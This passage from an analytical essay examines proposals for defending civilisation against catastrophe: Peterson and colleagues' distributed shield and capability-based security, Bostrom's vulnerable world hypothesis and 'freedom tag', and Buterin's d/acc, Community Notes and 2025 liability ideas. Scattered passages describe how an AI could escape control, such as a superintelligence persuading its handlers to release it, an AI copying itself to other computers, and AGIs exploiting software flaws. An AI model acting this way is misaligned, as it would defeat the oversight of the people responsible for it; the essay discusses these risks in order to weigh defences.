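- **Mutual.** Citizens watch the authorities as closely as the authorities watch them, as David Brin advocated in *The Transparent Society* (1998). This could hold abuse in check, but nobody would have any privacy.
- **Automatic, with agreed tripwires.** A decentralised network of software agents collects the information and shows none of it to people unless it meets criteria that everyone agreed in advance.

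They prefer the automatic kind, though they admit it would be difficult to build. A later book chapter, the Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*, compares it to a bomb-sniffing dog, which reacts if a bag contains explosives and reveals nothing else about the contents. The chapter adds a further objection to mutual monitoring. Even if everybody can see all the footage, a government or a large company can afford to analyse far more of it than a private citizen can.

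ThinThread, a surveillance system started by William Binney when he was a senior official at the US National Security Agency, is a precedent of sorts. It encrypted data about individuals, and analysts could decrypt a person's data only if a judge found probable cause to link that person to serious crime. The agency cancelled ThinThread just before the attacks of September 2001 and eventually replaced it with a similar system that lacked the filtering and encryption. This history suggests that engineers can build privacy protections into a surveillance system, but that whoever owns the system can remove them.

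### Why secure computers come first

Every watcher runs on a computer, so an intruder who takes over enough of those computers controls the shield. Peterson and colleagues therefore treat secure computing as a precondition for everything else they propose.

They also claim more broadly that a world safe against artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that exceeds people at all intellectual tasks, must already be safe against cyber attack. Even if the first developer locks its AGI in an impenetrable box, knowledge of how to build such systems will spread, and other people will build their own and release them. Those systems will often be able to find flaws in the computers they meet and invent ways to exploit them. They are then limited by the rules that other systems enforce, and that enforcement is only as reliable as the computers it runs on.

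The argument that insecure computers would be a serious problem seems right, but "must" is probably too strong. As Shulman argued, an AI system that might lose a conflict can have good reason to cooperate, even if it could break into some of its opponents' machines. Secure computers are also not enough. Bostrom suggested in 2003 that a superintelligent system on secure hardware might persuade its handlers to release it. Peterson and colleagues could not rule this out but did not find such gullibility plausible.

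They favour capability-based security, a technique that dates from the 1960s. On a conventional personal computer, a program can usually do most things that the person who started it can do, so a card game can read that person's tax returns. Under capability-based security, the game starts with access to nothing, and the operating system gives it unforgeable tokens for particular things, such as the file that stores its high scores. Without a token for the tax returns, the game can't open them, and someone who hijacks it through a bug gets access to little beyond the high scores.

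This protection doesn't depend on how clever the hijacker is, provided the operating system and hardware enforce the tokens. Peterson and colleagues say most of the necessary techniques have existed since the 1960s and 1970s, and would be adequate if society could rebuild all its computing on them.

### Genetic takeover and the adoption barrier

Society can't easily do that, because it has already built a multi-trillion-dollar collection of software on insecure foundations. Peterson and colleagues hope for a "genetic takeover", a term from a 1982 book on the origin of life. In such a takeover, a new system grows up inside the old one, works alongside it, and replaces it only after becoming widespread. Personal computers, for example, complemented mainframes at first and eventually displaced them.

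Their other analogy is with earthquakes. A city full of unsafe buildings gradually becomes safer, without demolishing them all, because its building code requires owners to reinforce them when they renovate. The analogy is helpful but makes the plan look better than it is in two ways. A building code is compulsory, whereas a genetic takeover requires people to choose the new system. And an attacker, unlike an earthquake, looks for whatever hasn't been reinforced yet, so partly replacing a society's systems protects it less than partly retrofitting a city's buildings does.

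Peterson and colleagues doubt that a disastrous breach would make governments and companies rebuild their systems properly. They think people would probably put even more effort into established techniques that "do not and cannot work", because those count as best practice. A better technique looks experimental, and few managers want to experiment in an emergency.

The incentives before a breach are no better. They report a rule of thumb that widespread adoption becomes very unlikely if a secure method costs even 3% more than an insecure one. A small company can rely on attackers preferring larger targets, like a hiker who only has to outrun the other hikers to escape a bear. By the time the company is a target itself, it can afford to manage its security problems without fixing them. The AI models that broke into real systems in 2026 could still use weak passwords, which fits this account.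 (Liability for hacked equipment, which Buterin proposed in 2025, is one attempt to change the incentives.)

Peterson and colleagues saw some hope in cryptocurrencies. Bitcoin and Ethereum were under constant attack, and users who lost money had no recourse, so insecure systems failed early and visibly. But their main example of a failure is awkward for a theory of decentralised protection. In 2016 attackers used a known bug in The DAO, a program on Ethereum, to take $60 million worth of Ethereum's currency. The Ethereum community responded by creating a new version of the system in which the theft had not happened. Peterson and colleagues call this "a terrible precedent", since it showed that people could override rules that were supposed to be beyond anyone's control. They cite Buterin's announcement of the change, so they were following his work six years before he wrote about defensive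 acceleration, though this does not show that he had read theirs.

Cost is another obstacle. They estimate that computing on Ethereum costs at least ten thousand times more than computing on a specially designed secure processor, which they already considered too expensive for anyone to adopt. The recommendation they consider most urgent is to upgrade the electric grid's software with capability-based security, and nobody could run a grid at that price.

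### Easy nukes

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and came up with the idea of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass.

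Szilard could not have kept the secret for long. Telling his colleagues why they should stop publishing would have spread the idea, and few of them would have listened without a reason. If a government closed every physics department, the expelled students would try to guess why. It could also confiscate glass, but some pieces would remain. Sooner or later people would destroy cities for money, out of hatred, or just to see what would happen. In Bostrom's optimistic version, governments survive through informants, police raids and on-the-spot executions, while in the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

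Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey, and humanity cannot put one back. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation moves far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition".

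That condition has three features. States can't reliably prevent individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual". He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half lasting over a decade.

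Easy nukes are only one way for a world to be vulnerable. A new weapon might reward whichever state strikes first. Billions of people might each have reasons to do something slightly harmful that together adds up to a disaster, as with a much worse form of global warming. Or scientists might accidentally cause a catastrophe with a technology they had reasonably judged safe.

The economist Robin Hanson is sceptical. In a reply also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he says he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage, whether with guns, germs or computer hacking. He also worries that extreme cases make bad policy, just as hard cases are said to make bad law. His first point is a good reply to anyone who claims that the world is visibly becoming more vulnerable, but it is weaker against Bostrom, who worries about a sudden discovery. Nielsen (2024),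 in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy, an expert in explosives, was sure the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy could not have learned otherwise from a graph of earlier explosions. But without a trend to measure, it is very hard to say how probable a black ball is, and so how much freedom people should give up to guard against one.

### The freedom tag

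Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, policing individuals so well that almost no serious crime succeeds, and establishing effective global governance. He thinks the first two have limited promise, which leaves policing and governance. Stopping all invention would be a catastrophe in itself, and even if most would-be destroyers changed their minds, the few who didn't might be enough to cause disaster. He still supports differential technological development, but he doesn't think it can protect a world in which destruction stays much easier than defence.

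To show what very effective policing might look like, he imagines a "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a "freedom tag", a device with multidirectional cameras and microphones. It continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI systems classify what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, they send the feed to a "freedom officer", who can ask the wearer for an explanation or send a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own. The software blurs intimate body parts, and AI systems and people monitor the officers.

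Bostrom calculates that the world could monitor everyone for less than 1% of its GDP if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, a hypothetical price. In 2019 the total would have been roughly $1.1 trillion, under 1% of world output at purchasing power parity and a little over 1% at market exchange rates. He thinks the system might save money, because it would nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes.

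Bostrom does not present this as a recommendation, and the Orwellian name is a deliberate reminder of how people could use such a system. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He offers no judgment on whether more surveillance and global governance would be good overall. He does claim that the hypothesis gives people a reason to want both, and that this reason gets stronger as the hypothesis gets more probable. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that laboratories don't need their own machines. He would also promote outbreak monitoring and better air filters, which are hardening in the ordinary sense.

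Bostrom discusses building a surveillance system in advance and leaving most of it unused, because building one would take many years, while a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond. Peterson and colleagues also distrust plans that wait for a disaster. Bostrom thinks the loss of a few great cities would create overwhelming support for universal surveillance, whereas Peterson and colleagues think a great cyber attack would send people back to familiar methods. Both could be right, since frightened people will probably adopt whatever is already available.

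### When one success is enough

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. One in a million is 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. If each of them made one attempt and a surveillance system missed one attempt in a thousand, about eight would succeed. Eight destroyed cities would be horrifying but fall short of his threshold for devastation, whereas a single release of a virus that can kill billions could exceed it. To have a 99% chance of stopping all 8,000 attempts, the system could miss only about one in 800,000.

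Distributed watchers can reach that level if their coverage overlaps. If three independent watchers monitor every laboratory and each misses one attempt in a hundred, only one in a million will get past all three. But watchers that run the same software or share a list of dangerous DNA sequences will tend to miss the same attempts, and in the worst case 80 succeed. Eighty also succeed if the watchers divide up the world and the one responsible for 1% of the people does nothing.

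A distributed system needs overlapping watchers of different designs, with no gaps between them. That requires at least as much watching as Bostrom's scheme, even if people see far less of what the watchers record. Bostrom would close the gaps through global governance, which could compel a reluctant state to monitor its citizens, whereas Peterson and colleagues would need every state to agree. They point out that the illegal drug trade continues on a huge scale despite growing surveillance, and that a secret weapons laboratory could use the same hidden channels, which is a problem for both proposals.

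A shield can also react after an attack has begun, which Peterson and colleagues think is much more achievable than preventing every attack. How much this helps depends on the weapon, since doctors have some time to respond to a virus as it spreads, but nobody has time to respond to a nuclear explosion. Nielsen calls cheap and simple instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage "recipes for ruin". Whether something is such a recipe can depend on existing defences, since a deadly pathogen may do little harm to an immune population. But he thinks there may be "dominant" recipes that are extremely difficult to defend against in any circumstances. Hardening fails against those no matter who runs it, and the only protection may be to stop people from discovering them.

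Neither proposal deals easily with an AI system that attacks on its own initiative. A freedom tag could record somebody typing the command that starts the system, but not the system copying itself to another computer. Peterson and colleagues would rely on many AI systems with different owners and goals to restrain each other, much as the branches of government do under the US Constitution. They argue that if people can control the first AGI well enough to give it good goals, they can also stop it from taking over, and can spread the technology widely instead. That may be technically feasible, but the leading developer would have to give up its lead.

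### Who watches the watchers

Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government under a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Even an unused system carries a risk he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", because someone may later use it to oppress people.

The Foresight Institute adds that great power attracts people who want to abuse it. If good people get the job anyway, they become targets for extortion. And rivals who fear a world government may attack before it can form. (Buterin later made his own case against relying on a single protector.)

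Bostrom mainly replies that engineers could require several independent parties to give permission before the system operates, and show each official only what they legitimately need. In a footnote, he suggests removing identities from suspicious footage, sending it to 100 random citizens, and passing it to the authorities only if at least ten think it warrants investigation. He also argues that a careful project in calm times might prevent a worse one in a crisis.

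With these safeguards his system looks much like the automatic monitoring that Peterson and colleagues prefer. But if seven parties must all agree, any one of them can switch the protection off, and if four are enough, four can conspire. Permission rules also don't help if the police and the army answer to one government that ignores the rules, which is why the 2017 proposal distributes the force as well.

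Distributing the force also leaves problems unsolved. If one watcher attacks somebody, the others can see it and respond, but they may never know if it secretly passes on private information. The Foresight Institute concedes that such leaks are much harder to police. False readings from dishonest sensors are another unsolved problem. The institute admits to a "great fear" that the shield would itself be a permanent military takeover. It defends the attempt by arguing that automated surveillance and enforcement are probably coming anyway, with fewer controls. As a modest first step, it proposes that every machine able to kill people should carry a recorder, with the footage made public after perhaps twenty years.

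Both systems would also tempt hackers. Bostrom notes that the authorities would not need to break any codes, because the tags would show them everything people typed. Anyone who broke into the feed would therefore get the world's passwords. His proposal needs secure computers at least as much as the distributed one does, so it faces the same adoption barrier.

Surveillance might create some of the people it is meant to catch. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that if policing drifts towards totalitarianism, it will radicalise more people and so call for still more policing. He names this effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death. He recommends working against totalitarianism, deradicalising potential destroyers, and mapping which technologies are likely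 to lead to dangerous ones, so that researchers can avoid inventing the dangerous ones.

A novel is thin evidence for the size of such an effect, and Bostrom's reasoning suggests it may be modest. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from easily used weapons by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether devastation would take one determined person, a thousand or a million, and he treats each factor of ten as about equally likely. Halving the number of such people covers less than a third of one factor of ten, so if the possibilities span four factors of ten, it makes a difference in about 7.5% of cases. Likewise, surveillance that doubled the number would add only about 7.5%. Deradicalisation and oppression would therefore both matter less than one might expect, unless they changed the number enormously.

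Bostrom warns that research into risks can increase them by spreading dangerous information, and a reliable map of the black balls would be very useful to anyone who wanted to find one of them. Ćirković presents his ideas mostly as additions to Bostrom's, and he accepts that in an unlucky world something like the Panopticon might be necessary.

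## Buterin's 2023 essay on defensive acceleration

In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a "techno-optimist manifesto". He called for renewed enthusiasm about technology, built through markets and capitalism, and rejected what he saw as an ideology of stagnation. On 27 November Buterin published *My techno-optimism*, which Fortune (2023) described as a 10,000-word response to the manifesto. He shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm, but he thinks people must choose which technologies to speed up because markets won't reliably favor the right ones.

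Buterin was also bothered by many plans for making AI safe. Ten days before the essay appeared, OpenAI's board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, without a detailed explanation, and employees had threatened to quit en masse. Buterin took this as a warning about plans that give a few people "extreme and opaque power" and rely on them to use it wisely.

### Speed and direction

Buterin's main evidence that technology does good is life expectancy, which rose enormously over the last century in both rich and poor countries. The two world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward appear as dips on his chart, but the dips are much smaller than the long rise. If technology does this much good, people die when it is delayed. He thinks regulators took too long over vaccines against Covid and malaria, for example.

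Buterin grants that technology also does harm. Often, he writes, version N of a civilisation's technology causes a problem and version N+1 fixes it. London had its Great Smog in 1952, and its air has become far cleaner since. He found heavy smog when he visited China in 2014 and often found clean air there by 2020. But he doesn't think such fixes happen by themselves. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels improved because decades of concern about the climate led engineers to work on them and governments and companies to fund research.

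Profit alone would probably not have led factories to filter their smoke, because an owner who burns cheap coal keeps the savings while the neighbours breathe the smoke. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) points out that safety is often a public good, which markets undersupply because people benefit from it whether or not they pay. He mentions a price on carbon as one way to change a market, and notes that Buterin doesn't really specify which changes he wants.

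AI is the exception to Buterin's general optimism, because he sees it as a new kind of mind that could overtake people. After a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic he would expect islands of civilisation to remain, whereas a hostile superintelligent AI might leave nobody alive. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he put the chance of a terrible outcome such as extinction at 8% or 9%. He had lowered it slightly from 10%, partly because AI had progressed more slowly over the previous year than many people expected. (The slowdown did not last.)

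He also fears some futures in which people survive. He cites a Chinese proverb, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away", about the limits of even a despot's attention. AI could remove those limits, and robot soldiers would not refuse an order. He worries that if OpenAI can serve more than 100 million customers with 500 employees, a political elite of 500 could tightly control a whole country. Even if the machines in charge were kind, people might have no more say in events than pets do.

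Nielsen replies that people still hold the world chess championship even though computers play far better than any human. This is true, but the championship is closed to computers, and a company or army that excluded them might lose to a rival that used them.

### Four kinds of defence

Buterin first divides defensive technology into the world of atoms and the world of bits. He splits atoms by scale, into large physical things and biology. He splits bits into cyber defence and information defence, based on how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is.

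For large-scale physical defense, Buterin is more interested in supplies than in missile shields. Most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains, not from the blasts and radiation. A village with its own solar panels and food can keep going when the ports close, much as Starlink's satellite terminals kept Ukraine connected during the Russian invasion. Solar panels are also hard to use as weapons.

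His simplest biological defence is clean indoor air. Buterin suggested to 80,000 Hours that if filters or ultraviolet light cleared the air in about a minute instead of an hour, a virus that each infected person would pass to 18 others when nobody is immune might instead reach nine or fewer, without anyone changing their behaviour. At nine, the virus would still spread terribly fast, but the third round of infections from a single case would contain 729 people instead of 5,832. That would leave more time for the other measures he wants, such as early detection and vaccines.

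Buterin has put a great deal of money into this area, largely by accident. In 2021 he received a huge quantity of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, as a gift. He gave much of it to a Covid relief fund in India, expecting the fund to raise at most $25 million from it, but the fund raised about $470 million. Part of this money went to Balvi, an organisation that funds open-source work on air filtering, masks, vaccines and epidemic detection.

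In cyber defence he is keen on zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing anything else. A website might want to stop one attacker from posing as a million visitors. Many sites now make people click on pictures of fire hydrants, or treat whole countries as suspicious. With a zero-knowledge proof, a visitor's phone could use her digital passport to show that she is a citizen of some country, and give the site an identifier that doesn't reveal which citizen she is. The phone would produce the same identifier if she came back, so she could not pose as two people. The scheme still relies on whoever issues the passports, since a government could invent citizens. (Whether software itself can withstand AI attackers is a larger question.)

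Information defence deals with scams, fakes and false claims. People can disagree about who the attacker is in these cases, unlike when a thief empties a digital wallet. Some Bitcoin devotees, for example, sincerely consider Ethereum a scam and Buterin a scammer. He therefore looks for defences in which nobody is appointed to decide what is true. His favourite example is Community Notes, the system that the social network X (formerly Twitter) uses to attach corrections to posts.

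### How Community Notes chooses a correction

On Community Notes, users write notes, and other users vote on whether each note is helpful. A note is published only when raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. Under a simple count, the larger political camp would always win.

It does this by fitting a small model to all the votes. Each rater gets a number for friendliness, which is how much that person likes notes in general, and another for polarity, which is roughly a position on the political spectrum. Each note gets a polarity as well, and a number for helpfulness. In simplified form,

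predicted vote = rater's friendliness + note's helpfulness + (rater's polarity × note's polarity).

The algorithm searches for the numbers that best reproduce the actual votes. It infers who is on the left or the right from who votes alike, so it doesn't need political labels. The last term accounts for votes people cast because a note suits their side, and what remains is the note's helpfulness.

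Suppose 90 raters have a polarity of +1 and ten have a polarity of −1, all with a friendliness of zero. A helpful vote counts as +1 and an unhelpful vote as −1. One note insults a politician the 90 dislike, and another points out that a photograph is fake.

| Note | Helpful votes from the 90 | Helpful votes from the 10 | Total | Note's polarity | Note's helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults a politician | 90 | 0 | 90% | 1 | 0 |
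| Identifies a fake photograph | 63 | 7 | 70% | 0 | 0.4 |

The insult easily wins the vote count, but polarity explains every vote for it, so its helpfulness is zero. The photograph note averages 0.4 in both camps, which polarity can't explain. If the system publishes notes that score above 0.3, only the photograph note appears.

Buterin checked which real notes ranked as most polarised and which as most helpful. The most polarised were fiercely partisan in one direction or the other. One of the most helpful labelled a picture of a supposed drone show over Mexico City as AI-generated. Another corrected a tweet in which the novelist Stephen King said Covid was killing more than 1,000 people a day, when that was the monthly figure. That correction suited one side, but it was strictly factual, and people on both sides accepted it.

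His check was informal, and he already admired the system. It suggests that the algorithm sorts notes as its designers intended, but not that fewer people believe false things as a result, and some critics think the system has been totally insufficient. The system measures agreement rather than truth, so it can't correct an error that both camps share, and a true note that one camp angrily rejects may never appear. The false post also keeps spreading while a note collects votes.

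Community Notes is also only partly decentralised. Its algorithm is public and its raters are independent, but X can change the rules or turn the system off. Buterin would like web browsers to include a similar system that covers the whole internet. This would depend less on a single company if several browsers ran it separately.

### Mountains and freedom

Buterin wants easy defence for a political reason as well as to save lives. He thinks communities are bad at agreeing on whom to punish. When he proposed letting donors to an Ethereum grants scheme pay to reduce a project's funding, many people hated the idea. Good defences make some of these judgments unnecessary. A country that can make vaccines quickly has less need to pursue people who spread a disease, and one with secure computers has less need to violate people's privacy to catch each hacker.

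Buterin argues from history that free societies do better where attack is difficult. One of his examples is Switzerland, which leaves much of its power to its cantons and puts major decisions to referendums. He gives its mountains much of the credit for its survival, including in the Second World War. His other examples are the highlands of South-East Asia, where some peoples long stayed out of reach of the lowland states, and island powers such as Britain. He thinks people on the open Mongolian steppe, by contrast, had to conquer or be conquered.

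Counterexamples are easy to find. Albania is mountainous, and Enver Hoxha's communist government built well over 100,000 bunkers, which made it even harder to invade, while running one of the most repressive dictatorships in Europe. North Korea is also mountainous and repressive. Denmark is flat, and Germany overran it in a day in 1940, but it has been one of the freest countries in the world for most of the time since. A fair test would compare many countries and account for their wealth, their trade and the character of their neighbours. Buterin doesn't attempt one, so his claim is at best a tendency with large exceptions.

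The exceptions suggest that a lot depends on who gets the protection. Mountains protect whoever rules the valley, even a tyrant. Even in Switzerland, the men of one canton, Appenzell Innerrhoden, kept women from voting on cantonal matters until the federal court overruled them in 1990. Buterin accepts that a faraway emperor leaves room for local strongmen to steal and oppress. His claim seems more plausible for protection that individuals hold, since a well-encrypted message is as hard for a local ruler to read as for a foreign one.

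### What the name rules out

The name "d/acc" plays on e/acc, or effective accelerationism, a movement to speed up technological progress in general. In *d/acc*, Buterin explains the idea by asking what goes wrong if someone keeps only part of the programme.

Spreading powerful technology as widely as possible, without a focus on defense, may prevent one particular group from ruling the world. But as long as attack is easy, Buterin expects a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone setting himself up as everyone's protector and staying in power permanently. Some people who call themselves d/acc describe their focus as "OFFENSE".

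Buterin's example of defence that isn't decentralised is Bostrom's freedom tag, where the danger is that the central authority goes wrong. He sees a milder version of this danger in biotechnology, where companies resist public scrutiny of foods and vaccines. He also thinks compulsory vaccination during Covid provoked a political backlash that may last for decades.

Buterin disagrees with those who would keep decentralised defence but drop "acceleration", and try to slow technology or shrink the economy. He argues that people would lose the benefits of progress and that, unless a totalitarian government enforced the slowdown, whoever cheated most would get ahead. He concedes that restraint sometimes works for a while, as it has so far with the spread of nuclear weapons.

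A technology belongs to d/acc if it helps people protect themselves more than it helps anyone attack them, works without giving more power to a central authority, and moves technology forward. A pocket-sized, open-source air tester easily meets these criteria. The emergency measure Buterin proposed in 2025, an AI hardware pause that international bodies would control, is much harder to reconcile with them.

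### The problem of superintelligence

Buterin admits that his four domains do not yet deal with superintelligent AI, which he calls "the big elephant in the room". He considers two common proposals for handling it and doubts both.

The first is to let one international body build it. Buterin ran online polls asking whether people would prefer a single group to have advanced AI ten years before everyone else, or everyone to wait ten years. Waiting won all nine polls, seven of them by at least two to one, whether the single group was a company, a government or an international body. The polls were small and had self-selected respondents, which makes them weak evidence about the public, but they suggest that few of Buterin's technically minded followers would support a monopoly.

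The other proposal is to have many AI systems with many owners, so that none can dominate. Buterin likes the aim but suspects the balance would be unstable. Ethereum's community had to work hard to reduce the share of the network that ran on one program, Prysm, from above 70% to below 45%. With AI, the leader might also pull away if better systems improve themselves faster. If every system doubles in capability each year, a 10% lead remains a 10% lead. But if a system's percentage growth rate is proportional to its capability, a leader that starts 10% ahead will be eleven times as capable as the follower by the time the follower has grown tenfold.

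Buterin would prefer people to merge with AI. They would start with tools that keep a person involved at every step, then move on to brain-computer interfaces and perhaps eventually upload their minds. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, compared this to designing a fast aircraft around a living bird. Buterin answered that flight is easy to specify, whereas much of intelligence consists of political and social skills that people already have, and that current AI systems learn from human writing. Wiblin seems to have the better argument, because a machine that learns those skills from human writing can use them without being merged with a human. Wiblin also expects dangerous AI to arrive long before the interfaces are good enough.

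### The trail back to earlier authors

Buterin credits his main influence, the literature on differential technological development, and tells effective altruists that d/acc is a "re-branding" of that idea with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values.

*My techno-optimism* does not name Omohundro, Drexler, or Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, and the 2025 post does not mention Omohundro either. Buterin's term for the danger Omohundro described, "instrumental convergence", also appears in Bostrom (2012). Omohundro spoke that year at a conference that Bostrom's institute sponsored. The idea could easily have passed from Omohundro to Bostrom and then to Buterin, who was in touch with people worried about AI long before 2023.

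In December 2014, Buterin advised cryptocurrency developers to "reach out to LessWrong more", according to a post on that forum at the time, *Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin mentions LessWrong, discusses the various camps and ideologies*. LessWrong was one of the main places where people discussed the dangers of AI. In 2016, he argued that cryptocurrency designers and AI safety researchers faced the same problem of how a simple, rigid system can control a much smarter one. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on existential risk, commented on that piece. Buterin thanks Tallinn again in the 2023 essay, along with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superintelligent AI.

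The evidence that Omohundro read Buterin is much better. On 26 October 2014 he spoke to an Ethereum group in Silicon Valley about smart contracts, which are agreements written as programs that carry out their own terms. His slides, *Smart Contracts* (Omohundro 2014), mention Buterin twice. One example in them is a vending machine, which releases a drink only when it receives the coins, and whose lockbox costs more to break open than a thief would gain. On the last slide, Omohundro proposes using smart contracts to constrain robots and AI systems.

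*Cryptocurrencies, Smart Contracts, and Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2014) cites Buterin's design for Ethereum alongside Omohundro's own paper on the dangers of autonomous systems, and calls smart contracts "a natural way to impose legal and safety constraints" on AI. Omohundro doesn't give a detailed design, but a self-driving taxi, for example, could be made to collect fares only through a contract that withholds the money if the taxi has been speeding. This would work only on a system that needs what the contract controls, and a taxi that could steal its electricity might not need fares.

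Omohundro kept up the interest, lecturing at IBM on AI, robotics and smart contracts (Omohundro 2015). In O'Reilly's *Our future sits at the intersection of artificial intelligence and blockchain*, he called Ethereum the most advanced of the smart-contract ideas. So he was connecting AI safety with Buterin's work nine years before Buterin wrote about defensive acceleration. Buterin may well have heard of Omohundro, but none of this proves that he had read him.

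The link to Drexler is even less certain. Buterin mentions an "Open Agency Architecture", which would split planning, acting and interpreting information between separate parts of an AI system, with human feedback between them. Drexler proposed something very similar in *The Open Agency Model*, where different systems can plan, carry out and audit a task. But Buterin doesn't say whose architecture he means, and Drexler was not the only person to use the name. The architecture is also a way to organise AI systems, not the active shield that Drexler described in 1986.

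The only link to the active shield itself is a resemblance. Drexler and Buterin both want protection that is hard to turn into a weapon, but either could want that without having heard of the other. Buterin also praises web browsers, which stop an application from opening arbitrary files on the computer. Peterson and colleagues wanted similar limits on every program, but so do many security engineers, so this similarity doesn't show influence either.

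### Shields that help attackers

Many technologies serve both attack and defence. Ukraine, with hardly any navy, cheaply destroyed about a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. A country that wanted to start a war could use the same weapons, which is why Buterin is wary of military technology. An engineer might start working on it because of the war in Ukraine and find a year later that an army is using her work in a conflict she feels very differently about.

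Even a vaccine can help an attacker, because a government that secretly vaccinated its own soldiers could release a virus at less risk to itself. This is a reason to worry about defensive technology, but also a good reason to keep it open, since the advantage mostly disappears if everybody can make the vaccine.

Buterin accepts that the classification will never be perfect. He compares "defensive" to "freedom", a word people find useful even though they disagree about what it covers. He counts nuclear weapons as favouring attack and nuclear power as neutral. Accepting an imperfect label is reasonable for air filters and solar panels, which are easy to classify, but it is less helpful to somebody deciding whether to fund a drone or an AI system that finds flaws in software, because their classification is unclear.

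A vague label is also easy to abuse. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that when he recommends something to the Ethereum community, people change about 10% of what they do and redescribe the other 90% as part of his vision. An AI company could say that its next model is for defence and carry on as before. Wiblin raised the opposite worry, that officials could block almost any project by telling its developers to work on something more defensive. Buterin thought both complaints were fair but applied to any ideology. In a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), Buterin and Guillaume Verdon, a leading supporter of e/acc, debate whether anyone can or should steer AI progress.

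Good defences may also go unfunded. Buterin complains that many useful measures against disease aren't happening, even though they would need no coercion and perhaps $5 billion of public money at most. Some defences will attract investors. Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people found start-ups, opened a programme for defensive technology after his essay. Others, such as a vaccine recipe that anyone may copy, are hard to profit from.

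His latest answer in the 2025 post is "deep funding", which divides donations among projects that benefit everyone. Jurors only compare two projects at a time, saying which contributed more to a third, because people are bad at putting a value on a single project. In one famous study, people offered about $80 to save birds whether the number was 2,000 or 200,000. Competing AI models fill in the comparisons that no juror made, and the system gives most weight to the models that best match the jurors. This may divide a fund sensibly, but somebody still has to provide the money.

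### Whether the balance can shift

Extra spending on defence might not change the offence-defence balance much, since attackers can read the same research. Wiblin suggested that this depends on whether a machine is attacking another machine or a person. A machine's owner can repair a flaw as soon as anyone finds it, but nobody can alter the human body that quickly.

In reply, Buterin proposed using technology to shield people from danger. Rabby, a program for holding cryptocurrency, simulates a payment before it happens and warns the user about an unfamiliar recipient. An air filter similarly protects its owner, who doesn't need to know which virus is in the room. He was less sure about defending against radically new attacks. Wastewater tests that already look for Covid would probably catch a modified version of it, but a completely new pathogen would be harder to spot. He had no answer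 to advanced nanotechnology except, perhaps, uploading minds and keeping backups. So defenders can probably gain an advantage against familiar kinds of attack but lose it when a new kind appears.

The argument about version N+1 assumes that people survive version N. Londoners could clean their air after 1952 because nearly all of them had survived the smog. If a new kind of attack killed everyone, nobody would be left to build version N+1, and Buterin thinks AI could kill everyone. The long record of successful repairs gives little reassurance about this risk, because a civilisation that had been wiped out would not be around to look at its record.

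Buterin would presumably reply that d/acc aims to have the repair ready first. That is possible for general defences, such as clean air, but not for a vaccine against a virus that nobody has seen. Preparing defences also takes time. Critics told him that his programme was fine if superintelligent AI was fifty years away but not much use if it was five. In 2024 he answered that he gave some weight to both possibilities, and that people who want to delay AI should know how they would use the extra time. By January 2025 he considered the critics' point the most compelling argument against his essay. He acknowledged that he had offered no specific strategy for slowing dangerous AI down, and set out to find one.

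## Who pays for hardening: the liability and hardware-pause proposals of 2025

The critics Buterin took most seriously thought AI might match human intelligence within three years and become superintelligent within another three. They therefore wanted governments to slow the dangerous work while others built defences, even if this upset powerful people. In *d/acc*, Buterin says he would support liability for damage if these critics were right and, if liability was too weak, AI hardware that international bodies could switch off.

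Buterin is wary of most AI regulation because it is designed around the technology available when it is written. California's S.B. 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading model for about $6 million, and other developers were shifting their spending from training models to running them. Buterin also thinks that if a superintelligent AI causes a catastrophe, a military will probably be responsible, and governments usually exempt their militaries from safety rules.

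### Users, deployers and developers

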